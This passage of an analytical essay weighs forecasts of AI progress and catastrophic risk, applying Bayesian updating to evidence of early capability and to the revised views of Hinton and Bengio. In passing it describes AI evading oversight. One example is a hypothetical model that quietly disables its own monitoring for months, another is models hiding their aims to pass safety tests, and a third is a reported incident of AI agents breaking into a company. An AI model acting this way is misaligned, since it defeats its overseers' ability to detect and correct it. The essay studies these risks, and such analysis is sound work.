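| Level reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Level reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Level reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Most of the experts' figures are defensible individually, since things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, but all four surprises went in the same direction. If the questions were independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 0.2% chance of all four outcomes happening (21.4% × 25% × 43.5% × 8.6%). They were not independent, because faster progress in general would raise every score at once. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the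 least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for superforecasters.

The experts clearly did better than the superforecasters on AI, but it is less clear that they did so because they understood it. In the same tournament, experts were further off about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected more from technology than the superforecasters on AI as well, so their advantage there may be partly due to a general optimism about technical progress.

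On all the settled questions, experts working within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

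The most important result for estimates of catastrophe is that forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about risks by 2100. If the most accurate forecasters had been more or less worried than the rest, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. So far, a good record on benchmarks is very little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction to believe. The institute can look for a connection again when more questions resolve in 2030.

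The experts kept underestimating AI after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a benchmark of difficult programming tasks in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The five-year error is less dramatic when it amounts to two extra problems. But the following spring, the median expert forecast that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

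### What the experts said about mathematics

In August and September 2025, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a year later, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, followed in November.

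Scoring the probabilities as failures now would be unfair. Under the forecasting question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a solution published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that this rule may well have lowered the forecasts.

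The experts' reasons can already be judged. One domain expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Other pessimists thought that solving the problems would need entirely new architectures or deep conceptual breakthroughs. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Many of these people knew both mathematics and AI well. They could accurately describe what the models of 2025 did badly, but they were wrong about how long the weakness would last.

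Some insiders made better forecasts. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was working with a team of mathematicians and was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI announced its solution 20 months later. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, gave a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, twice the median expert's figure, and called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast. Mayland had no special knowledge of fluid equations, but he was skilled at judging whether someone with inside information was serious.

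That supports relying on insiders, but they also make many bad forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. The other four all overestimated AI, including Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence prove very little, except that practitioners err in both directions. Outsiders were no more reliable about mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035.

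### Why forecasts for 2025 went better

A different survey produced much better forecasts. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
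| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters had not spent longer in the field. About three quarters had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Their main advantage was that they were forecasting only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast nearly three. Mistakes about the speed of progress compound, so someone who expects a measure to double each year when it actually triples will be too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and about 3.4 after three.

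They also had more recent information. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The announcement served as prompt feedback and removed most of the error, as Kahneman and Klein would predict.

The respondents may also have succeeded because the survey attracted people who already believed in fast progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. If that belief explained their success, those who expected such machines early should have forecast better than those who expected them later. They did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. As in the tournament, people's long-term views had little to do with the accuracy of their short-term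 forecasts.

The respondents forecast the technology well but were much worse at predicting the behaviour of companies and customers. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges for it contained the true figure, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. Part of their error on Cybench seems to have come from misjudging companies too, as many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

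### Whose expertise counts

The case for deferring to practitioners starts with their experience of failures. They know which alarming results come from a bad test, which disappear after a day's retraining and which persist. They also know how much work it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a product that customers can rely on. Many of the people who worry most have never shipped a product, which partly explains Jordan's impatience with young safety researchers.

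Practitioners inside the leading companies can also see evidence that nobody else can. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it.

Kahneman and Klein also say that one mark of real expertise is the ability to recognise an abnormal situation, as a good doctor notices when a case fits no familiar disease. If AI systems began to resist control, the first person to notice something odd would probably be an engineer who had worked with dozens of normal ones, which is a good reason to listen when practitioners raise an alarm. Their silence is weaker evidence of safety, because a system that is good at hiding its aims would look normal to them.

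The case against deferring to these practitioners is that building a system is not the same as studying its safety. Yampolskiy compares this to construction, where someone may know everything about cement without knowing where to put the emergency exits. He also rejects the objection that safety researchers often don't write code, since a person can understand the danger of a biological weapon without working in a laboratory. Field's survey gives his argument some support, because many of the AI researchers in it were unfamiliar with basic ideas from safety research.

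Yampolskiy's comparison also reveals a weakness on his own side. People who place emergency exits can learn from a long record of real fires and crowds. No such record exists for AI that is more capable than its overseers, so even someone who has studied the subject for twenty years has not had the feedback needed to develop skilled intuition. Safety researchers know the arguments better than most engineers do, which is valuable, but they have not seen how those arguments turn out.

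He goes too far when he writes that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. By that standard, anyone who disagrees does not count as an expert, so the experts agree by definition. He also dismisses the opinion of most AI researchers, arguing that a vote cannot settle facts, although he earlier appealed to a broad consensus within the AI safety community. He makes a fair point that people whose careers depend on AI have a motive to think it safe, but people whose careers depend on its dangers also have a motive to think it unsafe.

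Some people who build AI systems also worry about them. Hubinger, Leike and Barak all work on making real models behave as intended, and none of them treats the risk as negligible. Their views carry some weight, but less than they otherwise would, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose such work. Eminence doesn't settle the question either. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award but draw opposite conclusions about AI's dangers, so their disagreement can't be explained by one side not understanding neural networks.

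### The same test for high estimates

People who think catastrophe is likely have no more experience with superhuman AI than LeCun has. Yampolskiy's 99% estimate depends on a claim about whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, which nobody has any practice doing. If Soares is right that a fatal mistake allows no second try, neither he nor anyone else can have learned from one beforehand.

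Worried forecasters have done better than most skeptics on timing, but they have not been reliably right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) are among the best-known forecasters of an early and dangerous acceleration. In August 2026, the member of their group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best researchers would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they called the speed-up that METR had estimated at Anthropic very unexpected. Three quarters of the people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, but their success with benchmarks does not make that figure any more credible.

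Some people who worry about AI risk reply that ignorance is itself a reason for caution. That is sensible advice about what to do, but ignorance doesn't make a catastrophe 99% likely. It counts equally against great confidence that the risk is low, because putting the conditional risk at 0.1% takes as much certainty as putting it at 99.9%.

An optimist might say that a very low risk estimate needs no special insight because it follows from history. People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has wiped them out. Kahneman and Klein recommend simple statistical rules over intuition when the available cues are weak, but such rules need a set of similar cases, and the two sides disagree about which cases are similar. The record is reassuring if AI is one more technology, but much worse if AI is more like a cleverer species arriving among less clever ones. Nobody can tell which comparison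 is right from knowing how to train a neural network.

Averaging many people's estimates won't settle the question either, although the median forecast in the tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Suppose one person puts the conditional risk at 0.1% and another at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.4%, a sevenfold difference. Forecasters have arguments for each method, but no outcomes exist to test which works better for this question.

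Technical expertise supports some parts of a low estimate far better than others. A skeptic who knows how present models fail can speak with authority about what AI will do in the coming months. He has much less authority when he gives dangerous capability a 2% chance over decades, because that estimate also depends on methods nobody has invented. An optimist who has trained models to behave knows more about controlling today's systems than almost anyone, but that knowledge supports her estimate of conditional risk only to the extent that dangerous systems resemble the ones she has worked with.

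Suppose a practitioner is 90% sure that future systems will resemble the ones she knows, and puts the risk in that case at 0.5%. In the other 10% of cases her experience is no guide, and she admits that the risk might be 30%. Her conditional risk is then about 3.5% (90% × 0.5% + 10% × 30%). Even if she learned to control familiar systems perfectly, it would fall only to 3%, because the unfamiliar systems would still pose the same risk.

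## How each view should change when capabilities arrive early

People can correctly update an estimate on new evidence even if it is partly guesswork. The skeptic who gives dangerous capability a 2% chance and the optimist who gives it 80% both start by estimating the total risk at 1%, but the same news should change their estimates by very different amounts.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose an AI system does something this year that most people had expected in the 2040s. The result had a 40% chance of appearing by now if dangerous capability will arrive within the practitioners' period, and a 2% chance if it won't. Dividing 40% by 2% gives a *Bayes factor* of 20, which means that the result is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then needs one multiplication:

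new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The skeptic's 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.408, or a probability of 29% (0.408 ÷ 1.408). He still gives dangerous AI a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so his total rises from 1% to 14.5% (29% × 50%). The optimist's 80% is odds of 4. Multiplying by 20 gives 80, or a probability of 98.8%. She still gives dangerous AI a 1.25% chance of ending in catastrophe, so her total rises from 1% to 1.2% (98.8% × 1.25%).

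Evidence about capability alone can never raise her estimate above 1.25% or his above 50%, because those are their estimates if dangerous AI is certain to arrive. The result should also have surprised her much less than him. Before it appeared, her figures implied a 32% chance of it (80% × 40% + 20% × 2%), while his implied less than 3% (2% × 40% + 98% × 2%).

Suppose instead that auditors discover that a model of ordinary ability has been switching off part of its monitoring, unnoticed, for months. Because the model is ordinary, the discovery doesn't affect estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive. But the discovery is 10 times as likely if dangerous AI would lead to catastrophe as it is if it wouldn't. The optimist's conditional risk of 1.25% is odds of 0.0127, which become odds of 0.127, or 11.2%, and her total rises to 9% (80% × 11.2%). The skeptic's 50% is odds of 1, which become odds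 of 10, or 90.9%, but his total rises only to 1.8% (2% × 90.9%).

| Evidence | Skeptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% × 50% = 1% | 80% × 1.25% = 1% |
| Early capability (Bayes factor 20) | 29% × 50% = 14.5% | 98.8% × 1.25% = 1.2% |
| Control failure (Bayes factor 10) | 2% × 90.9% = 1.8% | 80% × 11.2% = 9.0% |
| Both | 29% × 90.9% = 26.4% | 98.8% × 11.2% = 11.1% |

The skeptic's 1.8% estimate understates how much the control failure matters. By itself, the failure adds less than one percentage point to his total, but after the capability result it adds about 12 points. If he had ignored it because he thought dangerous AI was far away, his estimate of the conditional risk would be wrong when he needed it.

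These figures assume that the two practitioners agree on how likely each piece of evidence was, and that each piece affects only one factor. Real incidents rarely fit these assumptions. For example, OpenAI's agents needed considerable skill to break into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in was evidence about both capability and control.

The calculation also assumes that nobody counts the same evidence twice. A skeptic who gave each of the autumn's four main results a factor of 20 and multiplied them would get 160,000 and move from 2% to 99.97%. But the results shared causes: faster progress than he expected would make all four more likely, so the later ones should move him much less than the first.

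### How large a Bayes factor a surprise deserves

A factor of twenty is large for a single result. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how particular AI achievements would change their forecasts, and their answers imply much smaller factors.

The main forecast concerned a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined as *effective compute* growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute treats better algorithms as extra hardware, so a model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much, counts as a fourfold increase.

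The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When respondents were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. In odds, these changes imply a Bayes factor barely above 1 for the experts and about 2.5 for the superforecasters. If a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not, which implies a factor above 4. These factors are rough because they compare group medians rather than one person's answers.

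A result that people already expect should barely change their views. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, since many expected this by 2027 anyway. One participant gave it at least a 50% chance and suspected that developers would unintentionally train their models to do well on the benchmark. If someone gives a result a 50% chance, seeing it can at most double the probability she assigns to any other claim, whereas a result she gave a 5% chance can multiply that probability by up to 20.

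Noisy measurements should also change a view less. Cotra lost faith in her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR began warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November her original forecast looked much better than it had in March.

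One piece of evidence may also need several Bayes factors, one for each claim it affects. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated METR's study of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then run away to superintelligence. The study offered no decisive evidence that AI had caused the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

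Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He revised the first link sharply upwards. He revised the second only a little, because a doubling of speed refutes the most pessimistic views about shortages of computing power but doesn't rule out shortages slowing progress later. Since progress did get faster, someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that the third link is stronger than they thought.

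None of Davidson's links is about control. The pilot survey suggests that evidence about speed may do little to settle disagreements about harm. Respondents estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When respondents assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher.

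However, the groups may have had different scenarios in mind. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. The experts were also specialists in forecasting AI, and only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, so the survey is poor evidence about practitioners. METR calls its results only suggestive.

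### How early arrival changes conditional risk

In moving from 1% to 1.2%, the optimist assumes that early arrival doesn't change her conditional risk, but it could raise or lower that risk.

Early arrival leaves less time to prepare. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk falls almost to zero in about 50 years. He considers these numbers very uncertain and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

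An optimist at 1.25% may be relying on such a line without noticing. The line reaches 1.25% around 2071. If her estimate is low because she expects most of those years of research, and dangerous AI arrives ten years sooner, her conditional risk should rise to 11.25%, nine times as high. Her total after the capability result would then be about 11%, almost the same as if she had also seen the control failure. But if an optimist with the same estimate thinks AI will never have a motive to resist, or that its design will make it safe from the start, losing the decade should raise her estimate only a little.

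Calendar years are a crude measure of preparation, as McAleese's own reasons for drawing a straight line show. The easiest discoveries come first, which slows progress, but the number of researchers is growing and their work becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer. Researchers who can experiment on the kind of system that will become dangerous learn more than those who have to guess what it will be like. So if present methods lead to dangerous AI soon, people will have fewer years to prepare, but most of their work will have been on the right kind of machine. They will have more time if LeCun is right that something else has to replace language models, but they may have to discard much of what they have learned.

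Delay could also bring what McAleese calls a hardware overhang. As computers get cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including small ones with no safety team. If superintelligence arrived early, it would more likely be in the hands of a few large companies that inspectors can find, but governments and regulators would have had less time to decide what the inspectors should look for.

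Good behaviour from capable systems is evidence that control will hold. Suppose a powerful new model has a 90% chance of passing its safety tests if control will hold and a 60% chance if control will fail, since a model that hides its aims would usually pass too. If the model passes, the Bayes factor in favour of control is only 1.5, which reduces the skeptic's conditional risk from 50% to 40% and the optimist's from 1.25% to 0.84%.

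| Effect of early arrival on conditional risk | Skeptic's total | Optimist's total |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| The new systems pass their safety tests | 11.6% | 0.8% |
| Ten lost years add ten percentage points | 17.4% | 11.1% |

The skeptic's total rises more than tenfold in every row, so he should raise his estimate however time affects control. The optimist needs to know how time affects control before she can tell whether to raise or lower hers, because her total may fall below the 1% she started with or rise to 11%. Almost all of that range comes from the indirect effects of early arrival.

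Capable systems may also help with safety research, but safety will fall behind if they speed up capability research more. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research and makes safety research a fifth faster. Five years' worth of capability progress then takes two and a half years, in which safety researchers do three years' worth of work. Without AI's help, they would have done five years' worth by the time systems became that capable. This is a realistic worry because safety research depends heavily on choosing new research directions, which Newsroom America gives as an example of work that is hard to train by reward.

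When capabilities arrive early, people should also put less trust in the reasoning behind their failed forecast, including any beliefs about control that came from it. A practitioner with both grounds for a low estimate might see a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives and a 2% risk if it does, for a total of 0.2%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 raises the 10% to 69% and, if the 2% stays the same, her total to 1.4%.

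But suppose she based both of her numbers on one assumption, that AI improves slowly and engineers fix each problem as it appears. She was 90% sure that this assumption would still hold if dangerous AI arrived. She put the risk from such AI at 1% if the assumption held and 11% if it didn't (90% × 1% + 10% × 11% = 2%). If the surprise is five times more likely when the assumption is wrong, her confidence in it drops to 64%. Her conditional risk rises to 4.6% and her total to 3.2%, although she has seen no evidence about control. The pure skeptic, whose conditional risk is 50%, has hardly any confidence in control to lose this way.

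An optimist who predicted the early result may reasonably trust her picture of AI only a little more, because long-term views made little difference to accuracy in the one-year forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed. Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, could have agreed on every benchmark score for the coming year.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

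Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both publicly revised their views as skeptics should when capabilities arrive early. Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but obviously no longer thought so.

Hinton's reasons were about capability. He had long thought that computer models weren't as powerful as the brain, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He now pointed out that they know far more than any person does with far fewer connections, and that copies can pool what they learn. Fortune (2023) reports that he also suggested GPT-4 might have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

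Like the skeptic in the example, Hinton changed his mind about when AI smarter than people would arrive, and a remote worry became urgent. He did not say that an experiment had shown control to be harder than he had believed. Asked about solutions, he said he wished he had a simple one to offer, and that keeping smarter machines beneficial in a world with bad actors seemed very hard. But according to Fortune (2026), he thought in June 2026 that AI might still take up to 20 years to match Einstein.

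Bengio's case is more instructive because he described his earlier beliefs. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled having thought that human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had also spent two years on his own method for closing that gap. He ended up 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

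If Bengio's old view had allowed a 10% chance within 20 years, this change would take a Bayes factor of at least 81, because his odds would have gone from 1:9 to at least 9:1. That is more than 30 times the largest shift that the pilot's superforecasters expected from AI completing month-long research projects. People may underestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their views if it happened. Bengio was also rethinking the assumptions behind his old estimate, not just updating it on one result.

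When he revised his dates for human-level AI, he had not yet carefully estimated how dangerous it would be once it arrived. In 2019 he had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control, but he thought the problem would matter only in the distant future. Because he expected human-level AI to be far away, he also imagined that it would work quite differently from existing systems, which made safety research on it seem premature. After revising his dates, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

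Many capability skeptics are probably in the position he was in then. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 2% chance has little need to estimate the conditional risk. Whether it is 1% or 50%, his total is between 0.02% and 1%, which he can call low. Evidence that multiplies the odds of dangerous AI by 20 raises his 2% to about 29%, and his total could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 14.5%. He can no longer justify a low total without estimating the conditional risk.

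He is then likely to come up with the missing estimate under pressure, which makes it unreliable. People's first guesses about extinction can vary enormously with how the question is asked, and a researcher whose life's work is at stake has a motive to guess low. In an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits to that motive. He used to tell himself that if catastrophic risks were real they were remote, and that other people would find fixes in time. His belief about fixes was an unexamined estimate about control, and it depended on the risks being remote, because other people would have decades to find fixes only if dangerous AI was decades away.

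A skeptic can avoid this by estimating the risk conditional on early capabilities while he still thinks he won't need the estimate. If the surprise has already happened, he could start from other people's estimates, such as the panel's median of 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, though that figure excludes a takeover that kills few people. Until he has looked into the question, it would be more honest for him to give a wide range than a small number.

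### Bengio's revision on control

Bengio changed his mind again, this time about control. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to solve the problem, but now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

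Bengio said that AI agents had improved exponentially, as he had expected, so he had not become more doubtful about capability. He changed his mind because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, on what he calls Scientist AI. Developers would train such a system to make honest predictions about the world. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade anyone. It could help with scientific discovery and provide an independent check on more powerful AI agents. Bengio credited a line of thinking, not a single breakthrough, so his revision came mainly from a new argument. Arguments can justify large revisions, but nobody had yet built a Scientist AI as capable as the leading agents and tested whether it stayed honest.

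Bengio's public warnings then became more urgent. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In his open letter three weeks later, he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, but he also urged researchers to leave the leading companies and said that efforts like his lacked time. By late November a CBS News headline (2026) was quoting him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers."

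These statements fit together if a working method does little to reduce risk until companies use it. Suppose a safe design would reduce conditional risk to 1% if companies adopted it before dangerous AI arrived, and that the risk would otherwise be 40%. With a 50% chance of adoption in time, the conditional risk is 20.5%. If faster AI progress cuts that chance to 20%, the risk rises to 32%, even though nobody has found a flaw in the design. Bengio gives no such figures, but he had told Goldman that a technical solution was not enough. He also hoped to have one within "a reasonable number of years", before AI became too powerful, and faster progress makes that harder.

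### A panel that hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute recorded much smaller revisions than Bengio's when it repeated a question to its standing panel in April and May 2026, nine months after first asking it. Panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

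| Average expected level of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. The falls are hard to justify by any news from those nine months. Some panellists may have thought of a new obstacle, but some probably couldn't reproduce their earlier answer, and such noise can hide a real response to evidence.

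The record time horizon also nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 within three weeks of the survey opening. On 20 April, when the survey opened, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months. By 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the record had covered nearly nine tenths of the expected growth, measured in doublings.

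The 0.20-point change was not a reaction to this, since the survey closed three days later and many panellists had probably answered already. The change is also not necessarily small. If each level stood for a tenfold increase, as on the earthquake scale, 0.20 points would be a rise of nearly 60%. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century grew from 38% to 53%. The question was about AI's effect on society, which also depends on how quickly people adopt AI, so an expert could learn that AI was improving twice as fast as expected and reasonably change his forecast for 2040 very little.

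This panel shows that experts can be badly wrong about the next eight months and still barely change their view of the next 14 years, though it doesn't prove that they ignore evidence. A skeptic who follows the average expert will also react slowly. Even if the panel completely changed its mind about the speed of AI progress, its estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would rise only fivefold, from 2% to 10%. If dangerous AI became certain, the skeptic's risk estimate could rise by a factor of 50 and the optimist's by a factor of 1.25.

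### When no change is a reasonable response

A practitioner who hears about a spectacular result and keeps her risk estimate unchanged may be right to do so, especially if she expected the result. If she gave it an 80% chance beforehand, it can raise the probability of any claim by at most a quarter of its previous value. But she needs some record of having expected it, because almost any result looks predictable afterward.

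LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio in 2023 and did not become alarmed. This is defensible on his theory, which implies that a system could master language without understanding the physical world. For him, fluent text was nearly as likely if human-level AI was far off as if it was close, so the Bayes factor was near 1. Bengio had treated deliberate reasoning as the missing ability, so the same models gave him more reason to change his view. Their theories, and not only their temperaments, can explain why they reacted differently. LeCun should still change his view in response to results that his theory made unlikely.

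A practitioner may also already be nearly certain that dangerous AI will arrive. If she gives it a 95% chance by 2100, early progress can raise that by at most five points, so it affects her overall risk estimate mainly by making her expect dangerous AI sooner. If she has considered how the date affects control and concluded that it doesn't matter, she can leave her risk estimate unchanged.

The measurement may also be weak. A single time horizon with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours shouldn't overturn anybody's view. If benchmarks overstate performance in real work as much as Naam argues, even an accurate score deserves a smaller Bayes factor. But weak results can together be strong evidence if they support the same conclusion. Five independent results with a Bayes factor of 2 each would have a combined factor of 32, more than the single dramatic result in the example.

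A skeptic might instead accept that dangerous AI is closer and say that better control makes up for it. With dangerous capability at 29%, his total risk stays at 1% only if his conditional risk falls from 50% to about 3.4%. To justify that drop, he would need evidence 28 times as likely if control will hold as if it will fail. In the example above, a clean set of safety tests raised the odds that control will hold by a factor of 1.5, so he would need nine independent sets.
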